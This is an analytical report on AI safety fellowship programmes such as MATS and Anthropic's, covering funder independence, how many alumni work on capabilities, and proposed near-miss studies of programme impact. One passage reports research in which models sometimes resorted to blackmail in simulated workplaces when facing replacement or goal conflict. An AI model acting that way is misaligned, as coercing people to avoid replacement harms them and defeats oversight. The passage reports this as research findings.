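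Unlike most academic funders, an AI company sells the technology under study. If a student on a government grant finds that a chatbot is dangerous, the funding agency loses nothing, but the finding could drive away the chatbot maker's customers or delay its next release. A professor can also apply to another funder if the first one dislikes a proposal, whereas an Anthropic fellow depends on Anthropic for funding and, in most cases, for a mentor.

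A fellow also has less time to change direction than a doctoral student, who has several years in which to move away from the supervisor's first suggestion or even change supervisors. An Anthropic fellow has four months to produce a paper, which leaves little time to start again. Many fellows hope that the company will hire them, which gives them a reason to choose a project that its staff care about.

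The company's interest can also improve a project. Its researchers know which problems turn up in real products, whereas a professor might take years to learn whether a problem matters or even exists in practice. The company can also put a good answer to use quickly, as Anthropic did with a fellow's method for blocking jailbreaks.

### Criticism of the mentor's employer

The research areas in Anthropic's current call for fellows include scalable oversight (supervising AI on tasks that are hard for people to check), security, interpretability and model welfare. The call does not mention research on whether AI companies release models too quickly or keep their safety promises. The separate economics and policy track could cover some of this, and the other areas are described so generally that they could too.

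Fellows have published findings that make Anthropic's own products look bad. In one project, they tested 16 leading models from several companies, including Anthropic's Claude, in simulated workplaces where the models could send emails and read confidential information. Models sometimes resorted to harmful behaviour such as blackmail when they faced replacement or their goals conflicted with those of the simulated company. This is more embarrassing than Julius Adebayo's finding about one of Google's methods for explaining image classifiers, because people don't need technical knowledge to understand blackmail.

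Still, rival companies' models did the same, and the finding, though awkward for Anthropic's product, supported its long-standing public argument that advanced AI could be dangerous. A better test of independence would be a project on one of Anthropic's own decisions, such as whether it had tested a model enough before releasing it. Anthropic's calls for applicants highlight no projects of this kind.

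This does not show that Anthropic has blocked such research, since few newcomers would choose to spend four months investigating the company that pays them. Few doctoral students write a thesis about their own university's failings either. Research into AI companies is therefore unlikely to come from the companies' own programmes, though universities can do it.

### How many alumni work on capabilities

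The available figures differ a good deal:

| Figure | People counted | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS survey, early to mid-2024 | 72 alumni of the first four cohorts | Respondent ticks "working/interning on AI capabilities" | 1 person (1.4%) |
| Same survey with two replies from September 2024 | 74 alumni | Same | 3 people (4.1%) |
| Ryan Kidd's later ratio | MATS alumni in safety or capabilities jobs, number not given | MATS's career data | 1 capabilities job for every 8 in safety |
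| Christopher Clay's rough estimate | 647 current and former participants in nine fellowships | Works at a frontier lab, but not explicitly on a safety team | About 30 people (4.5%) |

MATS originally reported that 7% of alumni, or five people, were in capabilities work, but later corrected this to one person. Two of the five had not finished the programme early enough for the survey to cover them, and two others had replied only in September 2024, too late for the statistics. Including the two late replies would give 4.1%, which MATS considers misleading because that figure leaves out late replies from several other alumni. The objection is fair, but the correction also shows how much a few people can change the result.

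MATS also published the three alumni's own descriptions of their jobs, which show how hard this work is to classify. One was on Anthropic's pretraining team, which is plainly capabilities work because pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training a language model. Another did "alignment and pretraining" at Anthropic. The third worked at an incubator on start-ups meant to improve safety, which many people would not call capabilities work.

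MATS also told a reader that some alumni on lab safety teams had selected both alignment and capabilities. A single label would leave out part of the work of someone who divides their time between the two.

Kidd's ratio suggests that a much larger share of alumni work on capabilities than the survey does. If about 80% of alumni work in safety, one capabilities job for every eight in safety would mean that about 10% work on capabilities, or about 45 of the 446 people who had been through MATS by January 2026. People who had left safety research were probably less likely to answer the survey, and later cohorts may have had more offers from labs. MATS may also have classified some mixed jobs differently from the alumni. Kidd did not give the numbers behind the ratio, so it is impossible to tell how much each of these contributes to the difference.

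Clay's 4.5% measures something different from Kidd's estimate. It can include a lab's lawyers and policy staff, who don't build models, and it leaves out people doing capabilities work at smaller companies. It is also an average across nine fellowships. If all 30 people he counted had come from MATS, they would be about 14% of the MATS participants in his data, so the two estimates are compatible.

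About one in ten is therefore a reasonable estimate for MATS, though it depends heavily on one unexplained ratio. Comparable figures for Anthropic's fellows and OpenAI's residents are unknown.

### Whether one in ten is too many

In the forum debate about capacity-building, one participant used invented numbers to illustrate the argument that a small field like safety gains more from each recruit. If 10,000 people work on capabilities and 1,000 on safety, and MATS sends 500 recruits to each, the ratio of capabilities to safety workers falls from 10:1 to 7:1.

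Kidd went further, guessing that one new safety researcher could make up for about 100 new capabilities researchers, though he thought ten was not crazy either. By either estimate, eight safety jobs for every capabilities job is an excellent result.

These comparisons assume that the ratio is what matters. People who hold the race view worry about speed, and the example adds 500 people who are making AI more powerful. If safety research takes a certain number of years however many people work on it, a better ratio could still leave less time to finish it.

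The comparisons also assume that safety research does not itself speed up capabilities, which Kidd doubts. He told The Cognitive Revolution that "all safety work is capabilities work". His example was training on human feedback, which researchers developed partly to make models follow people's wishes. It also made chatbots useful enough to sell, which encouraged companies to build stronger ones. Kidd was unsure whether that research had sped up capabilities unnecessarily, and thought someone else would soon have developed it anyway.

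If he is right, job titles are a poor guide to what alumni contribute. A person on an alignment team could make a product more attractive, while someone on a pretraining team might remove dangerous material from the training data.

### Anthropic's tracks outside safety

Until early 2026, Anthropic's fellowship covered only safety and the closely related field of AI security. For cohorts starting in July 2026 or later, Anthropic added three tracks: reinforcement learning, machine learning systems and performance, and economics and societal impacts. It said it was extending the model to other teams because the safety programme had been so successful. USC Viterbi (2026) lists the same five tracks for January 2027, but the economics and policy track is now named after the Anthropic Institute.

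Some of the work in the reinforcement learning track is openly about capabilities. Fellows may build environments, which are practice tasks with a way of scoring the results, to make Claude better at something in their own field. They may also improve training data or work on the learning algorithms. But the track also includes environments for safety-related tasks, so knowing a fellow's track isn't enough to tell whether they worked on safety or capabilities. The systems and performance track is probably mostly capabilities work, judging by its name.

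Anthropic distinguishes between safety and capabilities projects. Constellation supports fellows on safety and security projects, while Anthropic directly supports those on "capabilities-focused projects". Anthropic plans to separate the applications in future. For now, it asks candidates which track they prefer but considers them for every track by default, so someone who applied to work on safety could get an offer to work on capabilities.

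Anthropic's description of a suitable candidate has also changed. In the earlier posting, it wanted people who were motivated by reducing catastrophic risks and excited to move into full-time safety research. In the reinforcement learning posting, it wants people who care about making AI safe and beneficial and are excited to move into "empirical AI research". A good capabilities researcher could easily fit the second description.

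This will make future hiring rates harder to interpret. Suppose a cohort has 60 safety fellows and 40 capabilities fellows, and Anthropic hires 20 from each group. It could report that it hired 40% of its fellows, but it would have hired only a third of the safety fellows, and half of the new staff would probably be working on capabilities.

The current figure probably doesn't have this problem yet. Anthropic says that at least 35% of past fellows joined the company to work full-time on safety, and fellows who started in the new tracks in July 2026 won't finish until November. The reinforcement learning posting is already less specific, since it gives only a rate of full-time offers.

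### Influence inside a lab, and who controls it

People who favour sending alumni to labs can reply that safety staff there influence models that millions of people use. The fellow's jailbreak method is a good example, because a university researcher could have published the same idea and waited years for a company to adopt it.

Kidd thinks a careful lab could also influence its rivals. If it sold a model that was nearly as good as the best one and clearly safer, other companies would have no excuse not to do the same, and governments could require it of them. But he told The Cognitive Revolution that the companies are at the frontier mainly to make money, and called the current race "very reckless".

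A safety researcher's influence inside a company depends on their job, which the employer controls. The company can move them to another team, stop using their results, or close the whole team, as OpenAI did with Superalignment. Safety and capabilities work require many of the same skills, so a person who builds environments to test whether a model deceives people could soon be building them to make models better at coding. Anthropic tells applicants that its staff work as "a single cohesive team" on a few large research efforts. This may be a good way to do expensive research, but it leaves an individual less room to keep working on a question that the company has dropped.

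A professor with a permanent post is much harder to reassign than a researcher at a lab, though professors do change subject when the grants run out. They also have no say in what a company releases. So compared with a university job, a lab job probably offers more influence while it lasts but less control over what to work on.

### What records would settle it

Anthropic could show who sets the agenda by publishing every project that mentors and fellows pitched for one cohort, along with who proposed each one and whether anyone took it up. A list of finished papers can't show which ideas the mentors turned down. MATS could state how many of its advisers work at labs without naming them.

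The most useful record of alumni would give each person's employer, team and main task at fixed points, perhaps 18 months and three years after the programme. Two people with no connection to the programme could classify the tasks separately, with a category for work that serves both safety and capabilities. If they often disagreed, precise percentages for each category would mean little.

MATS has already collected some of this. It surveyed alumni in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies, according to *Where do MATS alumni go?* The analysis lists all 15 respondents from one cohort as working at AI safety organisations and 87% of them as working at frontier labs. Both figures can be right only if most of these people had two employers or the survey counted labs as safety organisations. The table doesn't give each person's team or task, so it can't show how many of them were doing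 safety research.

Anthropic could start more easily by reporting jobs separately for each track, along with the team that each fellow joined.

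## What would have happened without the programmes

Even complete records of where alumni work would not show whether a programme changed anything, because labs, universities and nonprofits might have taken on the same people anyway, or found others just as good. None of the main safety programmes has published a comparison of its participants with similar people who did not take part, although most of the programmes probably have the data for one.

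### When a hire adds to the field

Suppose a former MATS fellow gets a job on a lab's safety team. According to *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (Thomas-Walters, 2026), this adds to the field only if the fellow would not have got the job without MATS and the lab would not otherwise have hired someone equally good.

A placement rate can't test either condition. A programme that admitted only people who were certain to get safety jobs anyway could report a rate of 100% without having had any effect. A programme that placed 20% of people who otherwise had almost no chance of such a job would have a lower rate but a much larger effect.

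The test is slightly too strict. The person who would otherwise have got the lab job may find another safety job or start a PhD, in which case the field has still grown. The test also fits founders poorly, because they create jobs instead of filling them.

Universities lose a fellow to a lab only if that person would otherwise have stayed in academia, and most new AI PhDs go into industry anyway. Suppose a lab hires 40 of its 100 fellows. Without the fellowship, perhaps 25 of the 40 would have gone to that lab or another company, ten to nonprofits and five to universities. The fellowship would then have drawn five people away from universities, not 40. How much that matters depends on who the five are, since a department can usually replace a good doctoral student more easily than a professor who can supervise safety research.

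Apparent gains should also be compared with what would have happened without the programme. Melody Guan did a PhD at Stanford after her residency at Google, but she had already planned to do a PhD before the residency began, so the residency did not give universities an extra doctoral student.

### An audit of 17 programmes

Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who is new to AI safety, audited 17 programmes, including MATS, Astra and the Anthropic Fellows Program. She has no stake in any of them. She used AI to search for their claims about results, then checked each figure against the live web page.

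| What the programme has published | Programmes, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| A comparison group, a follow-up of rejected applicants or a randomised trial | 0 |
| Outcome measures chosen before a cohort began | 0 |
| A full cost per outcome | 1 |
| A response rate for the survey behind its claims | 2 |
| Caveats about method next to its headline figure | 2 |

BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses, has raised $35 million. It claims that 25% of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months, but does not define the term or give the number of graduates. AI Safety Camp, which runs on $60,000 to $300,000 a year, is the only one of the 17 programmes to have commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. The assessors warned that the camp attracts people who are already interested in safety, so those who became much more involved afterwards might have done so without it.

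Thomas-Walters noticed that the richest organisations tended to share the least detail. Ryan Kidd of MATS thought the camp had commissioned its assessment because it was struggling to raise money, and that better-funded organisations had less reason to commission one. He may well be right, which would suggest that funders have not been demanding published evidence.

Kidd also said that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS's impact in detail several times but never published the results. Coefficient Giving may therefore have better evidence than the audit could find, but outsiders can't check it. The audit did not cover company residencies or PhD internships, and the companies do not seem to have published comparison groups for those either.

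### What alumni say about themselves

Programmes that discuss what would have happened without them do so by asking participants. In the 2024 MATS survey, which 46% of alumni answered, 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. In answer to another question, 14% thought MATS had brought their publication forward by one to six months, and 10% by more than six.

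The 78% is hard to interpret because it combines two very different answers. Someone who sees a one-in-ten chance that they would never have written their paper could honestly answer "possibly". The publications were also not all papers, and the most common kind was a post on the forum LessWrong.

People also find such questions hard to answer. One respondent, who had organised two conferences, ticked boxes to indicate that probably neither would have happened without MATS, that MATS had sped the conferences up by less than six months, and that it had sped them up by more than six months. They may have had different conferences in mind for different answers, but a percentage based on such answers can't be very precise.

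Thomas-Walters thinks the survey's most significant finding may be that 30% of alumni would have taken part unpaid, because people that keen would probably have entered safety research anyway. She suspects that MATS may be "measuring its selection function and reporting it as its treatment effect", meaning that its alumni may do well because of whom it admits rather than what it does for them.

This suspicion is reasonable, but the 30% figure doesn't prove it. Someone willing to work unpaid can still fail to find a good mentor, and the other 70% did not say they would have come without pay.

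Individual accounts can be more convincing. Marius Hobbhahn said that Apollo Research "would counterfactually not exist without MATS". As a founder, he is well placed to know how his organisation began, but less so to know whether somebody else would have done similar research. Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus, another safety research group, thought something like his group's agenda would probably have come about anyway, but more than a year later.

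A few alumni described drawbacks. One would probably not have gone into technical research without MATS and was unsure whether the change was for the better. Another thought they might have become a better engineer by staying in their old job.

### Comparing the last admitted with the first rejected

Thomas-Walters proposes a regression discontinuity design, a method that treats an admissions cutoff as a rough substitute for a lottery. Applicants who only just got in are probably very similar to those who only just missed. If the first group does much better afterwards, the programme is a likely reason. A study would work like this:

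1. Researchers choose the outcomes and publish their plan before looking at any data. Her main outcome is whether someone works full-time on AI safety 18 months after the admission decision, with publications as a secondary one. To learn about universities, researchers would also need to record whether each person was at a university, a frontier lab or somewhere else.
2. The organisers retrieve the application scores from past rounds and put applicants in order of their distance from the cutoff. They collected these scores to select people, so they need fresh consent or a documented legal justification to use them for research.
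3. Researchers look up what each person did next, mainly on LinkedIn and in conference proceedings. Ideally, whoever classifies the jobs does not know who got in.
4. They fit a line relating score to outcome on each side of the cutoff and extend both lines to meet it. The effect is the gap between them: τ = E[Y | score just above the cutoff] − E[Y | score just below it]. Here Y is 1 for a person working in safety and 0 for anyone else, so E[Y] is the share working in safety.
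5. They check for gaps in things the programme could not have affected, such as papers published before the application. A large gap would suggest that the two groups differed from the start.

If the lines reached the cutoff at 70% for admitted applicants and 55% for rejected ones, the estimated effect would be 15 percentage points.

The method works only if small differences in score mean little. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher who rated the promise of 60 junior safety researchers early on and again later. The average rating hardly changed, but individual changes had a standard deviation of 1.37 points on a ten-point scale. The two who turned out strongest had first been rated "somewhat above average" and "below average". This is only one person's judgement, but it suggests that selectors can't reliably separate applicants whose scores are close.

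MATS would be harder to study than a programme with a single ranked list. In summer 2026, only about a fifth of the people who passed its central screening got an offer from a stream, so comparing people just above and just below the central cutoff would reveal almost nothing. A better approach would be to compare the last people each stream accepted with the first it turned down, then combine the results across streams.

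Some of the people MATS rejected may also have joined Astra or another fellowship. If so, the study would estimate how much better MATS is than the next best option, and that could greatly understate the effect of fellowships in general.

### How many people a study would need

Small cohorts are a serious problem. In a simple comparison of two groups, the smallest gap that researchers can reliably detect is roughly

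d = 2.8 × √(2p(1 − p)/n)

where n is the number of people in each group and p is the share with the outcome. The figure 2.8 reflects two common standards: a 5% risk of reporting an effect when there is none, and an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d. With about half of the people working in safety, p is 0.5.

| People on each side of the cutoff | Smallest gap reliably detectable |
|---|---|
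| 60 | 26 percentage points |
| 120 | 18 |
| 300 | 11 |
| 1,570 | 5 |

Suppose 42 of 60 admitted applicants and 33 of 60 rejected ones were working in safety after 18 months. The gap of 15 percentage points would matter to funders, but its 95% confidence interval would run from about −2 to 32 points. The programme might have had no effect, or it might have raised the share of its participants working in safety by nearly a third of the group.

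A full discontinuity analysis needs even more people than the table suggests, because it also has to estimate how outcomes change with applicants' scores. Thomas-Walters gives cohort sizes of 60 for MATS, 30 for ARENA and 12 to 16 for LASR Labs, so most programmes could not do this alone. MATS has since grown. If it studied the 60 people nearest the cutoff on each side in each of five cohorts of 120, it would have 300 in each group, which would take less than two years at three cohorts a year. Smaller programmes would have to pool their data, and the result would then describe the programmes only as a group.

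In the discussion of the audit, someone from the Centre for Effective Altruism worried that people would take an inconclusive result as proof that a programme had failed. Another participant replied that a study can show failure only if it rules out effects large enough to matter. A study with 60 people in each group could rarely do that.

### What near-miss studies have found elsewhere

*The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) applies the same method to a Dutch scheme that gives early-career grants of €250,000 to people who have recently finished a PhD. Reviewers score the proposals, and the highest-scoring applicants win. Bol and colleagues compared applicants ranked one or two places above the cutoff with those one or two places below it.

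| Outcome | Just missed the grant | Just won it |
|---|---|---|
| Later applied for a mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Later won a mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Full professor in 2018 | 19% | 28% |

Eight years later, the narrow winners had received about €180,000 more in other grants than the near misses, not counting the first award. But there was no jump at the cutoff in publications, citations or the h-index, which combines the two.

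If a safety fellowship helps someone get a job because MATS or Anthropic is on their CV, it has changed who gets hired, but perhaps not how much good research gets done. Studies of fellowships should therefore measure research as well as jobs.

Some of the difference in the Dutch results arose because near misses were less likely than narrow winners to apply for a mid-career grant. Bol and colleagues found that the near misses had not left academia or moved abroad more often. Among those who applied, about 25% of the near misses and 44% of the narrow winners succeeded. If the near misses had applied as often as the winners and still succeeded 25% of the time, about 15% of them would have won a grant instead of 10%.

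Rejected applicants may be a poor guide to what would have happened without a fellowship, because the rejection itself may affect what they do next. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* argues that rejection can discourage people so much that they leave the field. If it does, part of the difference in outcomes between applicants just above and just below the cutoff comes from the harm of being rejected, which would not have happened without the programme.

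Rejection does not always hold people back, though. *Early-career setback and future career impact*, a study of applicants to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), found that those who narrowly missed funding later outperformed those who narrowly won it. The near misses received an average of $0.29 million less each from the NIH in the first five years, but this difference disappeared in the next five. Studies like this have to track people who leave research, because if weaker researchers drop out after a rejection, those who remain will look better.

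The effect can also differ between groups. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, a British study, found that grant winners generally later raised more research money but did not otherwise produce more or better work. However, women who won a grant improved their citations and influence in their field more than women who did not.

Leaf, which runs programmes for teenagers who want to do good with their careers, offers a closer precedent. Its *Lessons from two years of talent search pilots* describes a 2023 residential fellowship that attracted 755 applicants. Three months after the fellowship ended, Leaf and an outside researcher compared participants with narrowly rejected applicants, adjusting for differences between them. They found some positive changes, but fewer than they had hoped for given the cost, and Leaf decided to make its residential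 programmes a much lower priority.

The result is weak evidence about MATS, because three months is very short for a study of careers and the participants were 15 to 18 years old. But it shows that a small organisation can run a near-miss comparison and act on unwelcome findings. When Leaf later expanded its online courses, it again relied mainly on application numbers and what participants said about themselves.

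### Objections from people who run programmes

Someone who had worked with ML4Good, which runs short safety courses, objected that comparing applicants just above and just below the cutoff focuses on the wrong people. In a class of 15, the best three often seem to achieve more than the other 12 combined. Applicants that strong never come close to rejection, so the comparison would leave them out.

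Thomas-Walters replied that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, so the programme may make more difference to the weaker ones. Either view could be right, though Hobbhahn's account of Apollo Research supports the objection. Thomas-Walters accepted that the method estimates only the effect near the cutoff. That estimate could help a funder decide whether MATS should take 70 people instead of 60, but not whether MATS should exist.

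Kidd's worry that a lottery would waste mentors' time does not apply to a study of past admissions, because the mentors have already made their choices. Kidd also pointed out that the most valuable results, such as new organisations, usually take 6 to 18 months to appear. A study of a new cohort would have to wait for them, but many earlier cohorts finished more than 18 months ago.

Studying past admissions makes it easier to hide a bad result. As one critic noted, an organisation could analyse its own data in private and share them only if it liked the answer. Publishing a plan for the analysis and involving outside researchers would reduce this risk.

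For a programme like MATS, which mainly aims to get people into safety careers sooner, an earlier start is a benefit even for those who would eventually have entered the field anyway. Researchers could measure this benefit by comparing how long admitted and rejected applicants took to find their first safety job. They would need to check more than once, because someone who starts a year early counts as a gain after 18 months but may not after three years.

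Programmes also help employers choose whom to hire. A fellowship that changed nobody's career could still save a lab weeks of searching, and Thomas-Walters suggested asking hiring managers what they would otherwise have spent. Employers told MATS Research that academic references are of little use because "every professor says their students are brilliant". They suggested that mentors give each fellow a standard evaluation at the end of the programme, covering qualities such as judgement, speed and independence. Universities could use these evaluations to choose doctoral students, but labs probably have more to gain, since they hire all year round and often know the mentors.

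One participant in the discussion thought measurement was a distraction because, in their view, the programmes work and in any case do no harm. People who hold the race view would dispute that the programmes do no harm.

In response to the audit, ML4Good published an impact assessment it had previously shown only to a funder, and said it would aim to include a comparison group for its next cohort.

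### If supervisors are the scarce resource

A perfect near-miss study could show that MATS got someone a job, but not whether the employer would otherwise have hired somebody just as good. That depends largely on how many qualified people compete for each post.

Thomas-Walters cites a review by Weronika Żurek, who estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will finish research programmes in 2026. Even at 360 people a year, MATS would account for less than a fifth of them. The total may include some people twice, since many do more than one fellowship. According to the review, the field is short of senior mentors, experienced managers, grantmakers and people who can build programmes.

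If the field is short of senior mentors, the number of junior posts depends mainly on how many mentors there are. Suppose 200 researchers can each take on two newcomers a year. There will be 400 places whether 1,000 or 2,000 fellows apply. Another programme for 50 beginners might raise the standard of the people hired, but it would hardly change the number hired. Training one more good supervisor would add two places every year.

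University places are limited in the same way. When a former fellow starts a PhD with one of the few professors who work on safety, another applicant probably misses out. Colin Raffel probably did more for universities by returning from Google to become a professor, since he can supervise his own students.

The shortage of supervisors is plausible, but the evidence for it comes mostly from interviews and scattered posts. Thomas-Walters wants data on how long vacancies stay open, how many people apply for each post and why searches fail. The careers adviser 80,000 Hours is the only organisation she found that comes close to testing what employers would have done. It reported 15 cases in which an employer hired someone whom 80,000 Hours had recommended and whom the employer had not otherwise been considering.

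She suggests that when a former fellow gets a job, other programmes ask the hiring manager who the other finalists were and what the manager would have done if the fellow had not applied. A professor who takes on a former fellow as a doctoral student could answer the same questions, and also say whether the next applicant on the list would have worked on safety.
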